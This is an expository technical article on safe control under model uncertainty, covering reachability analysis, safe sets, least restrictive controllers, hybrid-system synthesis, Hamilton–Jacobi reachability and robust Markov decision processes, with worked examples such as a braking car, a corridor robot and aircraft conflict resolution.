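# Reachability Analysis and Robust Policy Improvement for Safe Control under Model Uncertainty

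## The control problem and the kinds of model uncertainty

Safe control is the problem of keeping a system out of harmful states while it does a useful job. For example, a warehouse robot has to move boxes without running into people. To choose actions well, a designer needs a model that predicts the effects of each action, and the model is never exact. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) trace the errors to imperfect equations of motion, noisy sensors and surroundings that may contain other agents with unknown plans.

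Two research traditions address this by preparing for the worst case the designer considers possible. Reachability analysis, from control theory, computes the states from which a system can still avoid failure. Robust policy improvement, from operations research (the mathematics of planning and logistics), computes the way of acting with the best guaranteed payoff over a set of models.

### Basic terms

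The *state* of a system is everything about it now that matters for what happens next. For a car on a straight road, position and speed will do. An *action* is what the controller chooses, such as how hard to brake, and a *disturbance* is an input it does not choose, such as a patch of ice. The *dynamics* are the rule that turns these into the next state:

x' = f(x, u, d)

Here x is the state, u the action, d the disturbance and x' the state one time step later. Braking for one second might slow a car from 20 metres per second to 15 on a dry road, but only to 19 on ice.

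A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions (control theorists say "controller"). "Brake whenever the car ahead is less than two seconds away" is a policy that depends only on the current state. A doctor who switches drugs because the last one didn't work follows a policy that depends on the history.

Operations researchers usually include chance in the model from the start. For example, a shop may have to order stock every evening without knowing the next day's sales. The standard model for such problems is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines an MDP as a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward for each transition, the probability P(s, a, s') of moving to state s' after action a in state s, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current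 state and action, so if the shop's sales depend on the weather, its state must include the weather.

Rewards arrive over time, and the usual way to add them up is the *discounted return*,

R(π, P) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where π is the policy, E the average over chance, and γ a discount factor of at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a profit of 100 today counts in full, the same profit tomorrow counts as 90, and a steady 100 a day adds up to 1,000. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance, each day, that the shop closes for good. The *value function* v gives the expected return from each starting state, so a full shelf before a holiday has a higher value than an empty one. For a designer who knows P exactly, the best achievable values satisfy the Bellman equation:

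v(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s, a, s') [ r(s, a, s') + γv(s') ]

The sum runs over next states s'. Some policy is then best from every starting state at once, and it does not need memory or randomness.

### Three ways to state what the model leaves open

All of that assumes P is correct. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, distinguish chance within a known model (aleatoric uncertainty) from ignorance of the model itself (epistemic uncertainty). For example, a trick coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails has the same odds on its first toss as a fair coin, but the probability of ten heads in a row is 1/2 for the trick coin and 1/1,024 for the fair one. *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2024) points out that more information can reduce epistemic uncertainty. One toss reveals whether the trick coin has two heads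 or two tails, but no number of tosses makes a fair coin predictable.

Ignoring this second sort of uncertainty can be dangerous even when there is almost no randomness around. In *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2022), a simulated drone had to reach a target position within a time limit while keeping its speed below 10. Its mass could lie anywhere from 0.75 to 1.25, and the experimenters set the random noise close to zero. They then flew it with a true mass of 0.75. A controller computed for the nominal mass of 1 did not reach the goal safely, and one computed for the whole range did. (This is a test at the very edge of the range, so it shows that the failure can happen and says little about how often it would.)

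A **bounded disturbance** d can take any value in a set D chosen by the designer, with no probabilities attached. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, treat the resulting problem as a game in which one player steers away from a forbidden set and the other steers towards it. In their air traffic example, the forbidden set contains the states in which two aircraft are less than five miles apart, and the second player is the other aircraft. Model error can be handled the same way, for example by including the drone's unknown mass in d. But the model then lets the mass jump from one instant to the next, so that the drone is heavy whenever it needs to climb and light whenever it needs to sink. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this may be far too pessimistic for a parameter that stays constant or changes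 slowly.

**A set of transition probabilities.** The model treats outcomes as random, but the designer does not know their exact probabilities. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explain that this uncertainty arises because people estimate transition probabilities from data, and the estimates have statistical error. Suppose the shop sold out on 30 of the last 100 days. The estimated sell-out probability is 0.30, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.21 to 0.39, and the *uncertainty set* contains every model with a sell-out probability in that range. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, use past observations to build an uncertainty set that contains the true parameters with probability 1 − β, then find the policy with the best worst-case performance over that set. Their guarantee therefore holds with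 confidence of at least 1 − β.

**A probability distribution over models.** A Bayesian designer gives each candidate model a weight and updates the weights as data come in. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, describe methods that do this for the function f itself, using a probability distribution over whole functions. Unlike a plain set of models, the weights distinguish a likely error from a very unlikely one. They also depend on which candidates the designer includes. If air drag grows with the square of speed but every candidate model has it growing in proportion to speed, more data will concentrate the weights around a wrong answer. Schoellig and colleagues list one of these methods, Bayesian linear regression, as overconfident when the designer has chosen the wrong building blocks for the model.

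We can convert between these descriptions, but we lose some information. Cutting off the improbable tail of a distribution over models leaves an uncertainty set. A bounded disturbance is the uncertainty set that permits any distribution over the next states f(x, u, d) with d in D. Each such conversion discards the probability weights, and a badly built set can then yield a policy that performs poorly in situations much more realistic than the worst case. *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control* also notes this danger.

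### Three demands on a policy

The designer must separately choose what counts as acting well under uncertainty. The strictest requirement is that the system *never fail*, meaning that its state stays out of the failure set (the states it must not enter) for all time, under every disturbance within the assumed bound. A system can be outside the failure set now and still be unable to avoid entering it later. For example, a car 20 metres from a wall and driving towards it at 30 metres per second has not crashed, but it needs about 56 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. Control theorists therefore work with *safe sets*, the states from which some policy can avoid failure forever.

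A designer may instead require that the system *fail with at most a stated probability*. This is often the strictest requirement available. If the model of the wind is a bell curve, gusts of any strength are possible, so no policy is certain to withstand them all. The period the probability covers matters. Brunke and colleagues state theirs for each time step, and a 99% chance of staying safe at each step means a 63% chance of at least one failure over 100 independent steps. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy by trial and error from rewards, often uses an even looser requirement, a cap on the expected total cost of safety violations.

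In operations research, the goal is a *good worst-case return*, which means choosing the policy π that maximises the minimum of R(π, P) over all P in the uncertainty set. This objective accounts for failure only through the rewards, so a policy can achieve it and still have a high risk of failure if the rewards do not penalise failure enough.

A courier robot, for example, might have three ways to handle a delivery. It can stay in the depot and earn nothing. It can cross a narrow bridge and earn 10, with a chance of falling off between 0.1% and 0.5%. Or it can cut across the railway tracks and earn 20, with a chance of collision between 1% and 3%. An accident costs 100 and forfeits the payment. The owner would like no accidents or, failing that, a risk of at most 1% per trip. The owner would also like a worst-case return of at least 5.

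| Policy | Accident probability | Worst-case return | Never fails | Risk at most 1% | Return at least 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the depot | 0 | 0 | yes | yes | no |
| Cross the bridge | 0.1–0.5% | 9.45 | no | yes | yes |
| Cross the tracks | 1–3% | 16.4 | no | no | yes |

The policy with the best worst-case return is the most dangerous one. A larger accident penalty would change that. Above 378, the bridge does better than the tracks, and above 1,990, staying at home does better than the bridge. But these thresholds depend on the accident probabilities, which the designer is unsure of. Discounting makes the problem worse over long horizons, since with γ = 0.95 the penalty for an accident 100 steps away shrinks to about 0.6% of its full value.

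### Why the two literatures belong together

For all their differences in vocabulary, the two traditions solve nearly the same equation. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) states the safety problem in discrete time as

V(x) = min{ g(x), maxᵤ min_d V(f(x, u, d)) }

where g(x) is the safety margin in state x, for instance the distance to the nearest obstacle, and V(x) is the smallest margin the controller can guarantee from there on. The robust version of the Bellman equation is

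v(s) = maxₐ min_P Σ P(s, a, s') [ r(s, a, s') + γv(s') ]

which holds when the worst-case probabilities for one state and action put no restriction on those for another. Both equations work backwards from the future and set the best action against the worst model. They part ways over how to combine what happens along the route. The safety equation keeps the worst moment, so nothing later can make up for a collision. The return equation adds everything up, and enough good deliveries can pay for one.

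The gap between them is small enough to bridge in practice. Suilen and colleagues explain that one can find the probability of reaching a set of states in an MDP by dropping the rewards from the Bellman equation and giving those states the value 1. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works in the other direction, presenting a safety equation in a form that reinforcement learning can handle, with transition probabilities and a discount factor.

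The two traditions also complement each other. A safe set specifies which states to stay in, but not which of the many safe policies performs best. A robust MDP ranks policies by their return and, as the courier example shows, may rank a dangerous one first. The obvious way to combine them is to rule out the actions that would make failure unavoidable and optimise over the rest.

*Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) follows Wiesemann and colleagues in using "policy improvement problem" to mean the search for the best worst-case return. The search does not require an existing policy to start from, although the name suggests improving one.

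### The 2016 proposal

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a survey of accident risks in machine learning, discusses both reachability analysis and robust policy improvement. One of the problems it covers is what a system should do when conditions are *out-of-distribution*, meaning unlike those in its training. For example, a speech recogniser trained only on clean recordings will do badly in a noisy room, and may still be confident in its output. Much research concerns how to detect such conditions, but Amodei and colleagues also asked what the system should do next. It could ask a human, but in an emergency there may be no time. They suggested reachability analysis (citing Lygeros, Tomlin and Sastry, 1999, and Mitchell and colleagues) and robust policy improvement (citing Wiesemann and colleagues) as potential ways to deploy a conservative policy under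 uncertainty. To their knowledge, nobody had yet combined this work with methods for detecting out-of-distribution failures. Researchers working on fallback controllers later tried to close this gap.

Amodei and colleagues describe two related approaches to safe exploration. In *bounded exploration*, a learning system may try any action inside a region where even the worst one is recoverable, as when a quadcopter practises high above the ground. *Trusted policy oversight* permits only those actions from which a trusted policy could still recover, so a dive is allowed as long as that policy can pull out in time. Amodei and colleagues contrast such methods with hard-coded rules, such as making a helicopter gain altitude whenever it gets too close to the ground. Such rules work when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all beforehand, which is unlikely for a system that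 runs a power grid.

The out-of-distribution proposal relies more heavily on the model than these related approaches do, because it switches to the conservative policy just when something has turned out to be unfamiliar. Whether that works depends on what is unfamiliar. If fog blinds a drone's camera, the learned vision system becomes unreliable, but mass and thrust are unchanged, and a landing manoeuvre computed from them is still sound, provided it doesn't need the camera. If a rotor cracks, the dynamics themselves may fall outside the set that the designer guarded against, in which case the guarantee for the landing manoeuvre no longer holds. The switch must also happen early enough, because if the alarm sounds when the car is 20 metres from the wall, the conservative policy can no longer stop it.

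## Safe sets and the least restrictive controller

For a controller to intervene in time, its designer has to know where the recoverable states end. For example, a car driving straight at a wall at speed v, with a guaranteed deceleration of a, needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. At 20 metres per second, that is 50 metres if a is 4 metres per second squared and 25 metres if a is 8. The safe set contains every combination of speed v and distance s to the wall for which s ≥ v²/(2a).

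Suppose full braking slows the car at between 4 and 8 metres per second squared, depending on the road. The guarantee has to use 4, so a car 30 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second is outside the safe set. This means that the worst permitted disturbance causes a failure whatever the controller does, but the car may still stop if the road is dry.

Most systems have no such formula, so control theorists start from a general definition and compute the set.

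### Controlled invariance

A set K of states is *controlled invariant* if a controller can always keep a system that starts in K inside K. For dynamics f, this means every state x in K has at least one action u that keeps f(x, u, d) in K for every allowed disturbance d.

Whether a state counts as safe can depend on the order of "at least one action" and "every disturbance". Suppose a tightrope walker can lean left or right while a gust blows left or right, and she falls unless her lean cancels the gust. She can always cancel the gust if she feels it before leaning, but if she has to lean first, neither choice is safe. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Controller Design for Hybrid Systems* (Tomlin, Lygeros and Sastry, 2000) has the controller move first, which makes its guarantees conservative.

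The safe set is the largest controlled invariant set that contains no failure state. A largest one always exists, though it may be empty, because the union of any two controlled invariant sets is also controlled invariant if each state keeps the action it had before. Bertsekas (1972), in *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, proved that this set contains exactly the states from which some policy can avoid failure forever, and that the policy can choose each action from the current state alone. Other goals can require a policy that also depends on time. For example, Kerrigan, Lygeros and Maciejowski, in *A Geometric Approach to Reachability Computations for Constrained Discrete-Time Systems*, describe a three-state system that has to arrive at one state after exactly N steps, which no fixed rule from states to actions can ensure.

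All this assumes that the controller has exact measurements of the current state. *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes* (Bertsekas and Rhodes, 1971) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a safe policy to exist in that case, but only sufficient conditions when the measurements are noisy. A system with noisy measurements can therefore fail the sufficient conditions and still have a safe policy.

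### Computing the set by elimination

The algorithm starts with every state that is not a failure and repeatedly removes the states that cannot be defended. Let K(0) be everything outside the failure set, and let

K(i+1) = { x in K(i) : some action u keeps f(x, u, d) in K(i) for every allowed d }

The algorithm stops when a round removes nothing.

A robot moves along a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 4. Reaching cell 0, a stairwell, counts as failure, and cell 4 ends in a wall. At each step the robot stays put or moves forward one cell. A disturbance also pushes it back 0 or 2 cells if it starts the step in cell 1 or 2, and 0 or 1 cells if it starts in cell 3 or 4. The robot's next cell is its current cell plus the move minus the push, limited to the range 0 to 4.

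| Set | Cells in it | Newly removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| K(0) | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | It is the failure cell |
| K(1) | 2, 3, 4 | 1 | Even with a move forward, a push of 2 leads to cell 0 |
| K(2) | 3, 4 | 2 | Even with a move forward, a push of 2 leads to cell 1 |
| K(3) | 3, 4 | none | The algorithm stops |

The safe set is {3, 4}. In cell 3 the robot must move forward, because if it stood still, a push would take it to cell 2. In cell 4 it can move forward or stand still.

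A check that looks only one step ahead would classify cell 2 as safe, because a robot there has not failed and can avoid failing on the next step by moving forward. But two pushes in a row will send it down the stairs, whatever it does.

K(i) contains the states from which the controller can avoid failure for at least i steps. Stopping the algorithm early therefore gives a set that is too large, which is dangerous because it includes unsafe states. With finitely many states, the algorithm can always run to completion, because every round but the last removes at least one state.

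A computer cannot check every value of a continuous quantity such as position, but it can sometimes handle whole regions. Bertsekas and Rhodes split each round into two steps. Suppose a drone has to stay between heights 0 and 10, gusts move it by up to 1 in either direction per step, and its motors move it by up to 0.5. The first step shrinks the target by the largest gust, so the drone has to aim for [1, 9] to be sure of ending up in [0, 10]. The second step finds the heights from which the motors can reach that smaller target, which are [0.5, 9.5]. Each further round takes another 0.5 off both ends, and after nine rounds only [4.5, 5.5] remains. Shrinking that by the largest gust leaves no height to aim for, so the tenth round removes everything. No height is safe forever because the gusts are stronger than the motors. If the motors could move the drone by 2, the first round would remove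 nothing and the whole of [0, 10] would be safe.

The same two steps work in higher dimensions when all the regions have flat faces and the dynamics are linear or piecewise linear. Kerrigan and colleagues show how to carry them out with standard geometry software. They also warn that it is easy to overlook input limits that depend on the state. In their model of a car, neither the brakes nor the wind can make the car roll backwards, so fewer inputs are possible at low speed than at high speed. Algorithms that assume fixed limits can give wrong answers for such a system.

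### When the iteration does not end

With infinitely many states, the algorithm may never finish. Consider a state x that doubles at every step unless the controller counteracts it, x' = 2x + u, where u can be anything from −1 to 1 and |x| must not exceed 10. The true safe set is [−1, 1], because beyond it |x| grows whatever the controller does. The algorithm gives bounds of ±10, ±5.5, ±3.25, ±2.125 and so on, halving the distance to the true bounds each round but never reaching them. After ten rounds the set ends at about 1.009. A system that starts at that edge can stay within the limit for ten steps but must then exceed it.

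Those sets do converge to the safe set. Bertsekas showed that convergence can also fail, with an example in which some unsafe states are never removed. The same thing happens with a balloonist who can load any finite amount of fuel before launch, burns one unit an hour and can never refuel. She can load enough to stay up for any given number of hours, so no round of the algorithm removes the launch pad. But no finite load keeps her up forever, so the safe set is empty.

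The problem arises because the choice is unlimited. If the tank holds at most ten units, the algorithm removes every state within 11 rounds. Bertsekas proved that the sets converge to the safe set under a compactness condition. In ordinary continuous spaces, continuous dynamics, an additive disturbance, and closed and bounded sets of permitted states and controls are sufficient. Most engineered systems have bounded actuators, so the problem in the balloonist example is mainly a risk with idealised models.

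### Forward simulation and stability

The *forward reachable set* contains every state the system can reach from its starting state, whatever the inputs. If it includes no failure state, the system is safe under any controller. But a safe policy can exist even when the set includes failure states. For example, a robot in cell 4 of the corridor can reach the stairwell by standing still through three pushes, but it also has a policy that keeps it safe.

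Counting only the states that the system cannot avoid reaching does not fix this, as Mitchell proved in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis*. His example behaves like a boat that drifts right at speed 1 and can steer up or down at speeds up to 1. It starts somewhere in a box between positions 0 and 2, and a rock occupies positions 5 to 7, centred on the same line as the box.

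If the rock is 4 high, every boat can miss it. The worst starting point is on the centre line at position 2, where the boat has 3 units of time to move 2 units sideways. If the rock is 8 high, that boat needs to move 4 units and hits it. The forward calculation is wrong in both cases, indicating a collision when the box is 8 high and the rock 4, and no collision when the box is 4 high and the rock 8. This is because it looks for places that some boat reaches under every steering plan, as if all the boats had to follow one plan, whereas a real boat steers according to where it is.

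Working backwards from the rock gives the right answer in both cases. The doomed region is a triangle on the upstream side, 2 units long for the small rock and 4 for the large one, and only the large rock's triangle reaches the box. The calculation has to include collisions at any time up to the horizon. If it checks only the boat's final position, it counts a boat that has passed through the rock as safe. The elimination algorithm avoids this mistake because it never restores a state it has removed.

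Safety also differs from *stability*, the property that a system settles down near a chosen state. *Effective Synthesis of Switching Controllers for Linear Systems*, by Asarin, Bournez and colleagues, describes convergence as, roughly, the requirement that the system eventually enters a small region and stays there, which allows any behavior beforehand. An incubator that heats to 45 degrees before settling at 37 is stable, but it kills the cell culture inside. Conversely, a robot can remain safe without ever settling if it wanders between cells 3 and 4 forever.

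For linear systems with enough control authority, Bertsekas shows how to compute a simple feedback law that both keeps the state inside an ellipsoid despite the disturbance and makes the system settle once the disturbance stops. He notes that a pure safety requirement has the drawback of treating large and small violations as equally bad.

### The least restrictive controller

A safe policy for the car is to brake at once and stay parked. Nobody would buy the car. But the safe set, which we can call K*, permits much more than that. For each state x in it, define the set of permitted actions as

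g(x) = { u : f(x, u, d) is in K* for every allowed d }

A controller that always chooses from g(x) never leaves the safe set. Any other action gives up the guarantee, since some disturbance would then carry the system out of K*, and from there the disturbance can force a failure. So g excludes only the actions it has to exclude, and control theorists call it the *least restrictive controller*. (It is really a menu of actions, from which an actual controller still has to choose.)

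Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, its computer chooses an action once per second, and its brakes can always slow it by at least 4 metres per second squared. An action is permitted if the car could still stop in time after taking that action for one second.

| Action for the next second | Smallest distance to the wall at which g permits it |
|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 81.5 m |
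| Hold speed | 70 m |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 59.5 m |
| Brake at 4 m/s² | 50 m |

At 75 metres the car may hold its speed or brake, but not accelerate. At exactly 50 metres it must brake fully.

Lygeros, Tomlin and Sastry (1999), in *Controllers for reachability specifications for hybrid systems*, turn this into a two-stage design method. They first compute the least restrictive controllers for the most important objective, safety, and then optimise efficiency among those. They apply the method to a steam boiler and to the flight modes of an aircraft. Because safety comes first, the second stage cannot choose an action that g excludes, however efficient that action would be.

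The second stage can still make a big difference. Say the corridor robot uses one unit of energy per move, and a push comes on one step in ten. A robot that always moves forward is safe and uses one unit per step. One that stands still in cell 4 and moves only from cell 3 is just as safe and uses a tenth as much. The odds of a push affect only how much energy the robot uses, so if the estimate of one in ten is wrong, the robot wastes energy but doesn't fall down the stairs.

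Tomlin and colleagues work through a highway version of the braking car. Automated vehicles travel in *platoons*, groups of up to twenty vehicles spaced a metre or two apart, and the task is to keep one platoon from hitting the one in front. The following platoon can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared, and the platoon ahead at up to 6. In an emergency, vehicles within a platoon may bump each other, which can speed up the first vehicle of the following platoon by 3 metres per second or slow the last vehicle of the platoon ahead by as much. In the worst case, both bumps happen immediately and the platoon ahead then brakes as hard as it can. The following platoon's best response is to brake as hard as it can too.

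If both platoons are travelling at 30 metres per second, these figures imply a safe gap of about 48 metres, compared with 15 metres without the bumps. The bumps may never happen, and a designer who left them out of the disturbance set would have computed a much larger safe set with an equally valid proof. When the gap is larger than the minimum, the follower can use any acceleration within its limits, and Tomlin and colleagues suggest using that freedom to improve passenger comfort, save fuel or lower emissions. They also caution against relying on intuition for the worst case. If the rules allowed gentle collisions between platoons, for example, full braking might no longer be the best response.

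In the formulation of Tomlin and colleagues, the least restrictive controller allows every action outside the safe set, because no action there is guaranteed to keep the system safe. A car 30 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second would therefore be allowed to speed up. A sensible designer adds a rule for this region, such as braking as hard as possible, since the car might still stop in time if the road is dry.

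### Systems that switch between modes

Many machines move continuously and also switch between modes, as an autopilot does when it goes from holding speed to holding altitude. Control theorists call them *hybrid systems*. Now there are two ways to leave a candidate set K, by drifting out or by jumping out, and Tomlin and colleagues extend the elimination algorithm to cover both. They use three operators:

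- Pre1(K) contains the states in K where the controller can force a jump that ends in K, whatever the disturbance does.
- Pre2(Kᶜ), where Kᶜ is everything outside K, contains Kᶜ itself and the states in K where the disturbance may be able to cause a jump out of K, whatever the controller does.
- Reach(G, E) contains the states from which the disturbance can steer the continuous motion into G without the state touching E on the way.

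Each round then computes

K(i+1) = K(i) \ Reach( Pre2(K(i)ᶜ), Pre1(K(i)) )

where the backslash means "without". In words, the round removes the states from which the disturbance can get the system out before the controller gets it to a point where it can jump to safety. The burden of proof falls on the controller. It has to be able to force its jump, while for the disturbance it is enough that a jump is possible. Computing Reach means solving a partial differential equation for the continuous motion.

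In their main example, two aircraft at the same altitude must stay at least five nautical miles apart. They cruise in straight lines until they are at risk of conflict. Then each turns 90 degrees to its right, flies a half circle, returns to its original heading and cruises on. The designer must choose when the turn may begin and how wide the half circle should be.

The algorithm finishes in three rounds and produces a rule for the switch. If the aircraft turn too soon, they come too close during the half circle or after it, so the controller has to block the manoeuvre until they reach a certain relative position. It may then start the manoeuvre at any time, but must do so if they reach the edge of the safe set. With a tight turn, some starting positions lead to a loss of separation whatever the controller does. A wider turn enlarges the safe set, and at a critical radius the manoeuvre always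 works, provided the aircraft detect the conflict early enough.

This example is easier than real air traffic. Tomlin and colleagues fixed both speeds and had both aircraft turn at the same moment with the same radius, so there was no disturbance to guard against. Their method allows for uncertain speeds, and they refer to other work for that case.

Hybrid models can also give a wrong answer without any sign of error. Tomlin and colleagues applied the algorithm to an airliner that has to keep its speed and angle of climb within limits, using figures for a DC-8. Some combinations within those limits are unsafe. For example, an aircraft climbing steeply at minimum speed will slow down further even at full thrust. Yet the algorithm stopped immediately and returned the entire permitted region as safe. The model let the autopilot switch between its five modes infinitely often in zero time, so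 the controller could avoid failure by preventing time from passing in the model. Control theorists call this *Zeno behaviour*. Requiring the aircraft to stay in each mode for some minimum time fixes the problem.

It is also harder to guarantee that the algorithm finishes. It always does for *timed automata*, in which the only continuous quantities are clocks. When each mode has constant rates of change and flat-sided switching regions, a computer can carry out every round exactly, but the algorithm may never finish. For richer dynamics, designers usually have to approximate the operators or settle for a guarantee over a limited time.

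### Where the ideas came from

Several fields arrived at this mathematics separately. At the RAND Corporation in the early 1950s, Rufus Isaacs studied dogfights and missile evasion as games between a pursuer and an evader. In 1962 the logician Alonzo Church posed the problem of constructing, from a specification, a digital circuit that meets it whatever inputs arrive. J. Richard Büchi, Lawrence Landweber and Michael Rabin solved it in the late 1960s and early 1970s by treating it as a game. Peter Ramadge and W. Murray Wonham later developed a related theory for controlling systems of discrete events, such as the opening and closing of valves. In line with this computer science tradition, Asarin and colleagues describe controller synthesis as replacing a controller that leaves many choices open with a more restrictive one whose every behaviour is acceptable.

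Control engineers encountered the problem in spacecraft re-entry and chemical plants, where some tolerances must hold with certainty. Bertsekas and Rhodes assumed only that disturbances lie in known bounded sets, and modeled "Nature" as an adversary who picks the worst ones. Their recursion runs for a fixed number of steps, and Bertsekas extended it to an infinite horizon the following year.

Viability theory, which the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin began to develop in the 1970s, applies similar ideas to economies and ecosystems. Its central object, the *viability kernel*, contains the states from which at least one course of events satisfies the constraints forever. In a fishery, for instance, it contains the combinations of fish stock and fleet size from which some schedule of catches preserves both the fish and a minimum income for the crews. This is the safe set when there is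 no disturbance. To allow for a run of bad breeding years, we need the stricter definition, in which the chosen catch has to work for every kind of year the model permits.

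## Hamilton–Jacobi reachability in continuous systems

The elimination algorithm labels each state safe or unsafe. For a continuous quantity such as position, a computer can store these labels only at some grid points, and the boundary could lie anywhere between a safe point and an unsafe neighbor. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability instead computes a margin for every state, positive if the state is safe and negative if it is unsafe. If the margin is 0.3 at one grid point and −0.2 at the next, the boundary is probably about three fifths of the way from the first to the second.

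### The safety value function

The function V in the safety equation is called the *safety value function*. It is the smallest margin the controller can guarantee against the worst disturbance. From here on, h(x) is the margin in the current state and is negative inside the failure set. A state is safe if V(x) ≥ 0 and doomed if V(x) < 0.

For the car approaching a wall, h is the distance s, and V is what remains of it after subtracting the stopping distance:

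V = s − v²/(2a)

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) uses the same example. At 20 metres per second with a = 4, V is 20 for a car 70 metres away and −20 for one 30 metres away. In both cases, the difference between h and V is 50 metres, the part of the margin the car needs to brake to a stop.

In discrete time we can build V one step at a time. Let V₀(x) = h(x) be the value when no steps remain. With k + 1 steps left, the smallest margin is either the margin now, which nobody can change any more, or the smallest margin over the remaining k steps. Those steps start from f(x, u, d). The controller picks u to make their value large, and the disturbance then picks d to make it small, so

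Vₖ₊₁(x) = min{ h(x), maxᵤ min_d Vₖ(f(x, u, d)) }

When another step changes nothing, both sides contain the same function, and this becomes the safety equation again:

V(x) = min{ h(x), maxᵤ min_d V(f(x, u, d)) }

For the corridor robot, let h be the cell number minus 1, so that only the stairwell has a negative margin.

| | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V₀ = h | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
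| V₁ | −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| V₂ | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| V₃ | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

The cells with nonnegative values in each row are those that survive the corresponding round of elimination. The last row also shows that a robot in cell 4 can guarantee never to leave it, by moving forward at every step, and that a robot in cell 3 can guarantee never to drop below cell 3.

Sign conventions differ between papers. Mitchell and colleagues have the controller maximise, as here, but treat a value of zero as unsafe. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games*, Margellos and Lygeros (2009) have the controller minimise, so positive values mean failure. In all the formulas below, V ≥ 0 means safe.

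### The Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation

In continuous time, f(x, u, d) gives the rate at which the state changes instead of the next state. Time t runs up to 0, so V(x, −10) is the smallest margin over the next ten seconds. The gradient ∇V lists how fast V changes with each state variable, and ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. The best rate the controller can guarantee is the *Hamiltonian*:

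H(x, ∇V) = maxᵤ min_d ∇V · f(x, u, d)

Mitchell and colleagues proved that the value function solves the *Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation*

∂V/∂t + min{ 0, H(x, ∇V) } = 0, with V(x, 0) = h(x)

A computer solves the equation backwards from t = 0. As the horizon gets longer, V decreases where H is negative and stays the same elsewhere.

For the car at 60 metres and 20 metres per second, with brakes that can slow it by up to 4 metres per second squared, the value at t = 0 is just the distance, 60. Speed does not affect this value yet, so braking does not change H, which is −20. A step of 0.1 seconds lowers V to 58. Because the same step lowers V more for faster cars, V now falls by 0.1 for each extra metre per second, and braking raises H to −20 + 0.1 × 4 = −19.6. The next step lowers V to 56.04. Braking raises H further as the horizon grows, until H reaches zero at five seconds and V settles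 near its exact value of 60 − 50 = 10.

*Level-set methods* carry out this calculation on a grid covering the state space. They are named for the level V = 0, which is the boundary of the safe set. At each grid point, the computer estimates the gradient from neighbouring values, finds the best action and the worst disturbance, and updates V. It repeats this until it has covered the horizon or the values stop changing. As with elimination, a calculation that covers only a ten-second horizon guarantees safety for only ten seconds.

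V can also have kinks, where its gradient does not exist. For example, in the middle of a corridor, the distance to the nearest wall shrinks if a robot moves toward either wall. Mathematicians therefore work with the *viscosity solution*, a weaker kind of solution that can have kinks. Mitchell and colleagues show that V is continuous, which lets them locate the boundary more finely than the grid spacing.

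### Why the adversary can freeze the state

Without the "min{0, …}" in the equation, the game's value depends only on the final state, so a trajectory that passes through an obstacle can be counted as safe. Suppose a drone starts at 0 and flies along a line at 1 metre per second, and a pole occupies the stretch from 3 to 4 metres. After ten seconds the drone is at 10 metres and its margin is 6, even though it has flown through the pole.

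Mitchell and colleagues fix this by giving the adversary one more input, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the system's velocity. At 1 the system moves normally, and at 0 it freezes. The adversary can now stop the drone at 3.5 metres, inside the pole, which makes the final margin −0.5. Slowing or freezing the system cannot create new failures, because the system still visits only states that it would have visited at normal speed.

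The extra input also explains the term min{0, H}. The adversary multiplies H by a number between 0 and 1 to make the result as small as possible, so it picks 1 when H is negative and 0 when H is positive. Recovering a margin that the controller has already lost therefore does not raise the value.

An alternative is to cap V at the current margin directly. Derajić writes this as

min{ ∂V/∂t + H(x, ∇V), h(x) − V } = 0

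In practice, the computer first updates V using H, then replaces V with h wherever V exceeds h. For a fixed failure set, the two equations have the same solution. The second also works when obstacles move and h depends on time. Freezing would fail in that case, because a frozen drone could be hit by a truck that it would otherwise have passed long before.

### What the disturbance can know

The disturbance in these equations responds to the controller's action. Mitchell and colleagues formalize this with *nonanticipative strategies*, rules that determine the disturbance from the control inputs so far. If two control signals are identical up to some time, the resulting disturbances must also be identical up to that time. The disturbance can therefore depend on the controller's current input but not on its future inputs.

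Real wind does not react to steering, but *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains that a guarantee must still cover the permitted disturbance that happens to be worst for the chosen control.

Mitchell and colleagues considered other assumptions about what each side knows. If both sides had to commit to complete plans in advance, the modeled controller could not react. If the adversary could see the controller's whole future plan, it would be unrealistically powerful. *State feedback*, in which both sides see only the current state, most closely matches real controllers but is harder to turn into an equation. Nonanticipative strategies never give a higher value than state feedback, so the exact solution can label a safe state as doomed but not the reverse.

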